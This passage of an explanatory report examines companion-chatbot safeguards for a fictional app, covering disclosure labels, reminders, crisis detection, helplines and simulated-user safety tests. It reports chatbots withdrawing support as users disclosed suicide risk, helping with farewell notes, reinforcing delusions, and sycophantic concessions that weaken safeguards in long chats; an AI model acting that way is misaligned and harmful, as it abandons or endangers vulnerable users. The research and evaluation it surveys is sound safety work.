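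Disclosure has had a much stronger effect on people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human. *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a tightly scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose what they were sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot told customers what it was before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

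Customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it, ended the call much sooner, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Fewer sales were lost when the disclosure came late, presumably because customers had already spent most of the call wrongly believing they were talking to a person. Sellers might be tempted to delay disclosure for this reason.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by cheating a cooperative partner. About half played with a human and half with a bot. The researchers told some players in each group the truth about their partner and told others the opposite.

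The bots were better than humans at keeping a partner cooperative, as long as the partner believed the bots were human. Revealing that they were bots lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the advantage. Players were still reluctant to cooperate after 50 rounds with a bot that rewarded cooperation. Telling another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot like a human made no difference. This kind of game is quite different from a conversation with Nora, but it shows that a machine's good behaviour does not necessarily overcome people's initial reluctance.

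Labelling a message as AI-written can also make it less comforting. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested the effect of who wrote a message separately from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages from untrained humans, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI was the author. Wakslak explains in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out. Accurate labels therefore removed the AI's advantage, and people felt equally heard by the AI and the human, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes.

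Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same penalty across nine studies with 6,282 participants. Everyone received AI-written replies about an emotional situation, some of them labelled as written by a human. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Ratings fell when participants suspected that the human had used AI.

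*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared ratings of advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". People rated the "human" advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than the "AI" advice and 0.28 more reliable, but no easier to understand. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the "human" advice would give it a higher empathy rating than a random reader of the "AI" advice would give theirs about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. People rated the "human + AI" advice no higher than the "AI" advice, so a doctor who discloses some help from a chatbot may lose as much goodwill as if the chatbot had written everything.

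### Why the results differ

The experiments look contradictory until one asks what people would have believed without the label. Roughly,

average effect of a label = share of users whose belief it changes × effect on each of those users

In the policy experiment, the share of people whose belief changed was about 2%, so the average effect was bound to be small. In the sales calls, customers who heard no disclosure could easily have assumed that a person was calling. The game and the empathy studies made the share as large as possible by telling one group that their partner or the author was human and another group that it was a machine. These studies measure the effect on people whose beliefs change, and few users of a companion app are in that position.

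| Setting | What people believed without disclosure | Measured cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Sales call | Probably that a person was calling | Purchases down by more than 79.7%, and shorter calls |
| Cooperation game | That the partner was human, because the researchers said so | Cooperation down by about 10 percentage points |
| Medical advice | That a human wrote it, because the label said so | Perceived empathy down by 0.27 standard deviations |
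| Chat about a policy | That it was an AI, in 98% of cases | No meaningful change in persuasion or warmth |

The effect on each person also depends on what they want from the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which a dialogue was about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. An argument can be good whoever makes it, but part of the value of sympathy is that somebody cares, and an AI label removes that part.

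People who choose a chatbot probably mind an AI label less than people whom researchers assign to a chatbot. The penalty was smaller among customers with AI experience in the sales experiment and among people who felt positively about AI in the study of feeling heard. Most research on AI empathy has assigned people to a human or an AI, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, but outside the laboratory people choose for themselves. When Rubin and colleagues gave participants a choice, the participants consistently preferred a human for emotional engagement. Someone who opens Lantern at midnight usually either has overcome that preference or has no human available.

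People may also still benefit emotionally from confiding in a chatbot when they are told it is an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people shared their feelings in a 25-minute conversation and benefited whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

Lantern can therefore expect to lose few customers by putting a label on its opening screen. If an operator loses many customers after adding one, those customers probably thought they were talking to people. So the operators with the strongest commercial reason to resist labels are often the ones whose customers most need them.

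### The dispute over reminders

Users who have been talking to Nora for three hours usually already know that Nora is an AI. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue that reminding users of this could be useless or even harmful. They published the argument in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, after New York and California had begun to require reminders. Some parts of their argument are much better supported than others. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out the argument, and Campos-Castillo explains it further in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*.

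| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Knowing that a companion is an AI does not prevent attachment | Several studies of people who are attached to chatbots and know what they are |
| Reminders may deepen attachment | Evidence that people confide in chatbots because they are not human, and that confiding builds closeness. The idea that a reminder would make people confide more is an inference |
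| Reminders may distress isolated people | Research on users who feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it is not human. The idea that reminders make this sadness worse is an inference |
| Reminders may lead someone to think of suicide as a way to join the companion | A wish to join the chatbot in one young person's final message, with no reported link to a reminder |

People can have an accurate view of a chatbot and still confide in it. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. Most did not believe that it could care about them or share their feelings, but they still told it highly sensitive things because its replies were helpful and reflected their situation in depth. The study can't show how common this is, because it included only people who perceived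 empathy in chatbots.

One weakness in the argument about attachment is that a reminder gives users no new reason to confide if they already know that Nora is an AI. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would need to show that people confide more when they are thinking about this fact. It is easier to believe that reminders cause distress, because a fact that someone has known for months can still hurt when it appears on the screen at a bad moment. Similarly, few people would think it harmless to remind a widower every three hours that his wife is dead.

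People who favour reminders reply that some users don't know they are talking to an AI. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that researchers who studied chatbot addiction think reminders within the chat could help, alongside better education about AI. They regard the safeguards companies have added so far as a step in the right direction but insufficient, because many design features and personal circumstances contribute to reliance. For users who had become emotionally attached, building relationships with people helped most. A reminder can't replace those relationships, but it could prompt a user to contact a friend.

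The two sides are closer than they first appear. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and want researchers to find out when to send them and when to pause them. They suspect that a reminder does less harm in a casual conversation than in an emotional one. But if an operator paused reminders during emotional conversations, a user whose conversations are always emotional would never get one, and that may be the user whose dependence is growing fastest.

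A label's effect depends heavily on its wording. Almost everyone who installed the app already knows that "Nora is an AI." New York's required statement that a companion "is unable to feel human emotion" addresses something users may be unsure about, as the steering trial's results on AI consciousness suggest, but it is also the wording most likely to upset a lonely person. Where the law allows it, Lantern could put the same fact more kindly: "Nora is an AI character and doesn't miss you while you're away, so take whatever time you need."

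### Break prompts and session limits

One advantage of a break prompt over an identity reminder is that it may give users information they don't already have. People lose track of time in a good conversation, so many won't realize they've been chatting for 90 minutes, and telling them doesn't imply that their companion is worthless.

The effect on use may still be tiny. TikTok built a tool that, by default, prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. In the company's tests, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to about 107, or 1.4%, according to internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). The documents also show that TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. A chatbot's break prompt might reduce use more than TikTok's did, or less if the user has to interrupt a character in mid-sentence. But if an operator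 announces a break prompt and never publishes its effect on use, outsiders have little reason to think it works.

Stronger measures put an obstacle in the user's way. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that interventions such as time limits, lockouts and delays have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling on social media, but have also annoyed and frustrated people. Chen and Gero tested six obstacles on 24 people doing short writing tasks with a chatbot. One hid each answer and revealed it for 15 seconds at a time, and another made people draft their own answer first.

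All six obstacles made the work slower and harder, but also made people feel that the writing was more their own. The same obstacle helped some people and hindered others, depending on what they were trying to do. Chen and Gero rejected a long wait before each answer because it seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. They wanted to keep people thinking, and did not test companionship or try to reduce use. The useful finding for Lantern is that effort achieves little unless it directs the user toward something they want. A ten-second delay only irritates people, but a prompt that offers to save the conversation and return to it tomorrow gives a tired user a reason to stop.

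A hard limit will reduce time in the app, though users may switch to another one. It can also cut someone off while they are describing a very bad day. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that some teenagers wanted to stop and struggled to. It nevertheless suggests gentle cues rather than rigid limits, written into the dialogue in casual, nonjudgmental language. It also cites experts' warnings that abruptly removing a chatbot can harm teenagers who rely on it every day.

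Having Nora suggest a break would probably be less jarring than a pop-up, but a character with that much influence over a user can also persuade them to stay. The suggestion should be brief and should not depend on affection. "We've been at this for two hours. Is this a good place to stop?" is enough. "I'm worried about you" may well start another half-hour of conversation.

### Who would see a three-hour reminder

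New York's law requires a reminder at least every three hours. Few operators publish how many sessions last that long, but an average is enough to calculate an upper limit. If sessions average m minutes, then

share of sessions lasting 180 minutes or more ≤ m / 180

because a larger share of such long sessions would, by itself, push the average above m. The limit is reached only if every other session lasts no time at all, so the true share is normally much lower.

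*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports usage on one chatbot platform, counting a new session after a gap of at least 30 minutes. Sessions averaged 6.883 minutes, so at most 6.883 / 180 ≈ 3.8% could have reached three hours. Users averaged 1.722 sessions during the study, or about 11.9 minutes in total, so at most 11.9 / 180 ≈ 6.6% of users could have seen even one three-hour reminder. The real figure was probably a small fraction of that.

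Few ChatGPT users appear to reach three hours a day either. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that 10% of the app's users spent 30 minutes or more on it per day in June 2025, up from 3% a year earlier, so the share reaching three hours must have been smaller. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, and so could have passed three hours on at most 15% of days.

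Companion apps are different. The Decoder reported that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on Character.AI, which means that at most 80 / 180 ≈ 44% of them could reach three hours on a given day. The more recent average of about 120 minutes raises that limit to 67%. But these are daily totals, and a person can easily use an app for three hours a day without ever doing so in one sitting.

Whether and when a user sees a reminder therefore depends on how the operator measures chat time. Suppose a Lantern user chats for 50 minutes before work, at lunch, after dinner and in bed, for a total of 200 minutes. If the count restarts after every 30-minute gap, this person never sees a reminder. If it covers the whole day, the reminder arrives during the last session, around when a lonely person may be least able to keep it from upsetting them.

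A three-hour reminder also comes too late for anyone who is confused about what Nora is, since most conversations end within minutes. It misses any dependence that builds up through short chats, such as the five-minute daily ones that Shi and colleagues studied. It reaches only the heaviest users, who are likely to know best that Nora is an AI and who may include many of the isolated people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

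### Choosing and testing a notice

Lantern could reasonably show a plain label before the first message and a small banner throughout the chat, since both are easy to add and help the few users who think Nora is a person. The intent disclosure fits well on the sign-up page, before the user has grown fond of Nora. For long sessions, Lantern could let users choose when to get a break prompt, with a default of one hour, and count time across the whole day. Any reminder that Nora is an AI could appear when a user opens the app, where it is less likely to interrupt someone who is confiding something, unless the law requires one during the chat.

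A randomised trial would show whether the reminders help. Lantern could give some users an identity reminder, some a break prompt and some neither, then compare how soon they stopped chatting, whether they came back, and how lonely or distressed they felt the next day. The trial should exclude anyone who shows signs of crisis. It would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in distress of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level.

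A rare but serious harm is much harder to detect. If a reminder doubled the risk of a severe reaction from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. Everyone in both groups would have to chat long enough to qualify for a reminder. If 1% of users do, the trial would need 4.7 million users in total. A small company like Lantern could not run that trial alone, but the largest operators could, or several smaller ones could pool their results.

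## Recognising and answering users in crisis

To leave people in crisis out of a trial of reminders, Lantern would need to be able to identify them. A crisis protocol is the operator's procedure for identifying and responding to these users. The software looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, psychosis or similar danger. When it finds them, it changes the answer or switches to a different model, and offers a helpline. In serious cases the operator may involve another person. The operator should also plan for the user's return.

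Any of these steps can reduce users' privacy, and people who fear the consequences may say less. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she kept from her therapist, parents and best friend. A protocol that always alerted someone might have helped her, or it might have discouraged her from telling even the chatbot.

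### How many users show signs of crisis

The most detailed estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.5 million |
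| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, so if the rates have not changed, today's numbers would be about a fifth higher than those in the last column. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results considerably. The user figure for suicide leaves out people who only hint at it. No developer appears to have published newer estimates of this kind.

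Surveys produce much larger numbers, as they do for emotional use in general. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a poll of 2,000 UK adults in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of these users, 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. These figures are self-reported and are not limited to a single week, but they suggest that both the help and the harm are common enough to matter.

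### Detecting signs of danger

A detector is usually a classifier, a program that reads messages and estimates how likely they are to indicate danger. The operator chooses how high the estimate must be to raise an alarm. As with the filter for identity questions, most alarms will be false, because few users are in crisis at any time.

Suppose 0.15% of an app's million weekly users are in crisis, and its detector catches 95% of those people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

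people in crisis = 0.0015 × 1,000,000 = 1,500

true alarms = 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425

false alarms = 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

share of alarms that are right = 1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%

One alarm in eight is correct, and the detector misses 75 people. If the same detector checked individual messages, only about one alarm in 22 would be correct, because just 0.05% of messages contain signs of crisis.

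Catching more people hardly changes this. If a detector caught all 1,500, only 13% of its flags would be correct. For a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users instead of 1%, the figure would be 59%.

Whether one in eight is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. If Nora asks a kind question, seven out of eight people get a question they did not need, which seems a minor drawback. If the alarm sends a message to the user's mother, seven out of eight messages frighten a family needlessly, and those users may never confide in Nora again. An operator therefore needs a different threshold for each step, and should require much stronger evidence before telling anyone else.

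Human review alone does not solve the problem. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the 11,410 alarms would take about 950 hours a week. At a billion users, checking them would be full-time work for nearly 24,000 people. A second automated check could reduce the load. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 1,280 true alarms and 500 false ones. But the two checks together would now miss nearly 220 people in crisis, and probably more if both missed the same hints.

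Hints are much harder to detect than plain statements. In one test that Peart and colleagues review, the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. People often hold back even when they seek help. In a study of 35 visits to British family doctors, only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. Doctors and nurses ask questions partly for this reason, and a chatbot can do the same when it detects something worrying.

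A low score is only weak evidence that someone is safe. Among 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. This figure leaves out everyone who lived, so it doesn't show how often such judgements are wrong overall, but it does show that many people in danger don't appear to be.

The software also has to combine warning signs that appear at different times. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. In the company's own tests, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% when signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations. Training to notice signs within one long conversation improved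 safe responses by 50%. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the 50% figure could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

A note like this is also a sensitive record of a user's crisis. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but its announcement does not specify how long. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary request as dangerous weeks later. Lantern could set an expiry date and tell users that such notes exist. Some users would then say less, but they would be making an informed choice.

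### Changing the answer

Once the software detects signs of danger, the operator can give the same model extra instructions, pass the conversation to another model, or block an unsafe answer after the model has written it. OpenAI has used all three approaches in some form. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

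Passing the conversation to a more careful model may improve the answer, but it can slow the chatbot's replies and change how it talks. A user who has just told Nora something frightening might take a sudden switch to formal language as rejection. Lantern could keep Nora's name and friendly tone while stopping the role-play and any talk of Nora's own feelings.

Being too cautious can also do harm. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a study in which OLMo, an open model, pulled back as people revealed more. A filter for harmful content would pass such an answer because it contains nothing dangerous, but the user has confided in the chatbot and been left without support. Peart and colleagues cite interviews with women who stopped seeking help after a doctor was dismissive. A chatbot that pulls back might have a similar effect.

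Other answers mix support with harmful help. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, reported that recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested the user was writing about their own suicide. A few also helped with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may urge someone to seek support and supply what they asked for in the same answer. An operator that checks only for a helpline number would count such an answer as a success.

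Refusing all such requests would be unfair to novelists and to people writing about a bereavement. The earlier conversation usually helps to distinguish them from users in crisis. Nora can help with a sad chapter if the user has spent a week discussing the novel's plot, but if they have spent that week describing hopelessness, Nora should set the writing aside and ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide. If Nora asks a novelist by mistake, the novelist can answer in a sentence.

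Lantern's protocol might look like this.

| What the user has shown | What Nora does | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| A single worrying remark, such as several nights without sleep | Helps with the request and asks about the remark | Nobody |
| Several signs together, such as hopelessness, withdrawal and loss of appetite | Puts the request aside, asks about suicide, and suggests a doctor, a friend or a helpline | Nobody, though the app keeps a short note that expires |
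| A stated intention or plan | Concentrates on immediate safety, gives the helpline or emergency number, and refuses anything that could help with the plan | A trained reviewer, then a trusted contact if the user has named one |

The lower rows also apply to goodbyes, so if a user says "good night" after stating a plan, the chatbot should ask whether they are safe.

### Offering a helpline

A chatbot's operator can refer a user to a helpline, where a trained person will listen, without telling anyone about the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT refers people to the 988 lifeline in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and an international directory elsewhere. To choose the right service, the operator needs to know the user's country but not their address.

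Any crisis hotline number a chatbot gives has to work. In a 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated American hotline number, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*. An operator can avoid this by keeping the numbers in a list that staff check and having the software insert them, rather than relying on the model to produce them.

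Some chatbots rarely mention helplines. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) found crisis referrals in 5.4% of the cases measured on the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, compared with 82.9% on general assistants. The companion apps also listened without judging less often than the assistants did, though they sometimes did so.

Giving a helpline number can still become a way to end an awkward conversation. Someone who has already called, or is too frightened to call, gains little from seeing the same number again. Nora could ask what makes calling difficult, mention a text service if there is one, and continue the conversation. Users who see the number every time they say they are sad may learn to ignore it or to hide their sadness, which is another reason to limit false alarms.

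### Involving another person

In May 2026 OpenAI began to let adults name someone it could alert about a serious risk of self-harm (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A trained reviewer then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour. If the reviewer agrees that the risk is serious, the contact gets a brief message that says self-harm came up in a worrying way but includes no part of the chat.

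OpenAI already offered a similar alert to parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's. The main difference is that an adult picks the contact and can remove them at any time, while a teenager may have had little say in the choice. A parent can act quickly when a child is in danger, but may also be the person the child fears. An adult may also fear a partner they named before the relationship became abusive. The message should therefore reveal as little as possible, and the reviewer should be able to decide not to send it.

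Voluntary contacts do not help people who have nobody to name. This group probably includes a disproportionate number of isolated users, for whom a helpline or an emergency service may be the only human alternative. Operators could contact the police, but in August 2025 OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to them, citing privacy. It did allow reviewers to report an imminent threat of serious harm to someone else. This distinction is sensible because a threatened third party has not chosen the risk and cannot switch off an alert, while an unexpected police visit can frighten a person in distress and would often be a mistake at the error rates above.

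People may confide less once they know that staff might read what they write. In a clinical interview study that Peart and colleagues cite, people who believed a virtual human was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed they were interacting with a person. Knowing that a reviewer might see the chat could remove some of that benefit. Vecchione and colleagues add that users who confide in general assistants often expect privacy that the law does not give them. Hiding the reviewers would keep people talking, but only by misleading them. Lantern should explain before a crisis what triggers a review, what the reviewer sees and who might hear about it.

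Nobody appears to have measured how many people stop confiding after such an explanation, or how many get help because of an alert. An operator could start measuring this by offering the contact feature to randomly chosen groups at different times and later asking volunteers what they had kept to themselves.

### Following up

A user who survives a bad night may open the app the next day to ask for a recipe. They may conclude that the night did not matter if Nora doesn't mention it, or feel watched if Nora opens with a list of what they said. A short question such as "Last night sounded very hard. Did you manage to talk to anyone?" lets them choose how much to say.

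The app needs its expiring note to do this, so deleting the note should also cancel the question. Lantern should not send notifications that use the crisis to bring someone back, however kindly worded, because the user might be away from the app to spend time with friends, which might be the best sign of recovery. Staff should also review a sample of alarms to check that the helpline number worked, Nora stayed in the conversation and the alert went to the right person.

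Following up only on crises would miss harm that builds slowly. Vecchione and colleagues found that reliance deepened over weeks of chats in which no single answer looked like an emergency. The crisis protocol has to work alongside the choices about what the chatbot is rewarded for and how human it seems, because it cannot correct those choices once a user is in crisis.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

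In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its safety rules. That October OpenAI estimated, from its own difficult test cases, that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

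Researchers have not established exactly why this happens. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe responses became less common as users persisted, and suggested two possible causes, though its experiments did not isolate either. A model may not use every part of a long conversation equally well, so a warning sign from hours earlier can have little effect on the next answer. Sycophancy may also contribute, because each small concession stays in the conversation and makes the next one more likely.

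*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) supports the second idea. When users kept exploring alternative explanations for a health problem, models became less confident in their first answer and worse at recognising a correct one. A despairing user who rejects every suggestion might similarly make a chatbot more likely to agree that their situation is hopeless. In companion apps, the cause can be simpler. When a chat becomes too long for the model to read, the software may cut or summarise the oldest messages and lose the first mention of suicide.

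Conversation length is one problem, but a user may also reveal their distress in pieces, none of which may look serious enough to act on alone. Peart and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this second problem from length. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote an everyday conversation in which a user asks for help with meals, messages and plans, then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five signs appeared in the user's twenty-first message. In the other, they were spread over five messages, ending with the twenty-first, so both conversations were equally long when the researchers scored the reply.

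All six models responded more weakly when the signs were spread out. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge the user's distress in 1% of replies when the signs appeared together and in 57% when they were spread out. The support workers expected almost the same standard of reply in both cases. Only one of them lowered it, in one of the nine scenarios.

The researchers suggest that developers' written rules may explain some of the difference between models. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information a user would want, while OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on what the user explicitly asks for. Nobody has tested this, but Lantern could do so cheaply by running the same conversations with and without a system prompt that tells the model to look out for the user's wellbeing during ordinary tasks.

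### Tests with simulated users

Testing a chatbot on people in crisis would be unethical, so researchers simulate them. A tester writes a profile of a person, including their circumstances, how they talk and how much they reveal. A language model plays this person for 10 or 20 turns, and a second model scores the chatbot's replies against rules that clinicians helped write.

A simulated user who reacts to each reply can show whether a chatbot recovers after a bad start, but the conversations then vary, which makes chatbots harder to compare than with a fixed script. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 messages from a user gradually losing touch with reality, and found four patterns of response. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) takes a middle course, keeping a simulated teenager's situation fixed while varying how openly they talk and how they react to refusals and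 suggestions.

Early tests were simpler. The RAND study asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times (HealthDay, *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, 2025). The chatbots' answers matched clinicians' judgements for the most and least dangerous questions but varied widely for those in between. In another 2025 study, general assistants failed to refer simulated teenagers to helplines or similar resources in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse (Science News, *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*).

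The largest test, by Transluce, ran over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models from eight developers. The newest models almost never encouraged suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that consumer apps were not generally safer than the models themselves, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

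Voss (2026) reports in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that in a later study, Scale AI's DistressBench, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised distress but failed to refer users to resources in about 35% of conversations. The two studies used different models and simulated users, so this does not mean that models got worse after the 25% result in 2025.

The next table combines results from Liao and colleagues, who tested chatbots with explicit suicidal thoughts and plans, and Peart and colleagues, who used hints. Liao and colleagues ran 960 conversations of 20 turns on the versions of the products that the public uses. The first column of figures gives the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour, so lower is better. The other columns give the share of replies that met the support workers' standard, so higher is better.

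| Product or model | Repeated harm in an explicit crisis | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85–93% | – | – |
| Replika | 77% | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% | 41% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 59% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 97% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 | – | 39% | 6% |
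| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 did fairly well when users described a crisis explicitly and very badly when they gave only scattered hints. The standard was demanding, since the support workers usually wanted more than a gentle suggestion to seek help. GPT-5.5 offered at least that in 71% of the conversations with scattered hints. An operator that tested it only on explicit statements would still have greatly overestimated how well it protects people.

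Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of the conversations but still behaved harmfully many times in most of them. On Character.AI, a character presented as a therapist did no better than one presented as a bully. People in distress are probably more likely to choose the therapist, so operators should test therapist characters first.

Both studies have weaknesses. Peart and colleagues tested the models without a system prompt and with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so their figures might understate how well ChatGPT does with its safety summaries. Liao and colleagues had six experts review the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the experts did not check how the scoring model applied them. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that rose most on companion apps when users revealed a plan. Claude came out best in both studies,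 although one used a Claude model as its judge and the other an OpenAI model, so the ranking is less likely to be the result of a judge favouring its own developer's models.

Transluce, Liao and colleagues, and Peart and colleagues tested models available by July 2026. They did not test the newest models on sale in December, which may do better or worse.

### Whose standard the scores use

Developers' own results are often higher. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's rules in 92% of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27% for the earlier version. For suicide and self-harm, compliance rose from 77% to 91%. Peart and colleagues report that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.5 at 86% on conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

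These figures measure how often a model followed its developer's rules on cases the developer chose. Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired answers about severe mental health symptoms. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the rise from 27% to 92% might suggest. However, the two comparisons used different conversations and different older models.

Clinicians also disagree about what a good answer is. In OpenAI's review, experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. In another study, cited by Peart and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritised safety and others prioritised keeping the person engaged or respecting their culture. An automated judge can be more consistent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found strong agreement (0.81)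 between its scoring model and a consensus of clinicians. But an automated judge still applies a standard that somebody chose, so operators should publish that standard along with the score.

### How little a clean test proves

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a suicide test by the company mpathic that used 300 role-played conversations designed by 50 clinicians. If a model passed all 300 conversations in a similar test, the tester could be about 95% confident only that its true failure rate was below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 (the same calculation as for Lantern's 200 goodbyes). Among 1.5 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a 1% failure rate would mean that 15,000 got a bad answer each week.

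Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Transluce's 50,000 conversations include only about 650 for each model version, and a version that never failed in 650 could still have a failure rate of nearly 0.5%. Dividing a test into smaller groups makes the estimate for each group less certain. If the 300 conversations were split equally among six languages, 50 conversations without a failure in one language would rule out only failure rates above about 6% for that language.

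The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Fifty conversations with the same simulated user may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than conversations with fifty different people. A test without shy teenagers provides no evidence about how the chatbot responds to them, however many conversations it includes.

Checking real conversations is hard because the people the detector misses are rare. In the earlier example, it missed 75 people among the nearly 989,000 users it did not flag. If staff read the chats of users chosen at random from this group, they would have to go through about 13,000 people's private conversations to find one person it had missed. Lantern would learn more, and invade less privacy, by asking for volunteers, reading chats that users report, and turning each failure it finds into a new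 test case. It should rerun all its test cases whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the detector.

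## Telling minors from adults

Lantern must identify which users are children before it can alert a parent, rule out romance or silence notifications on school nights. Age assurance is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. Methods that are harder to fool generally require people to reveal more about themselves.

### How the methods work and how often they err

| Method | What the user reveals | How it fails |
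|---|---|---|
| Stated age | A birth date | The user enters a false one |
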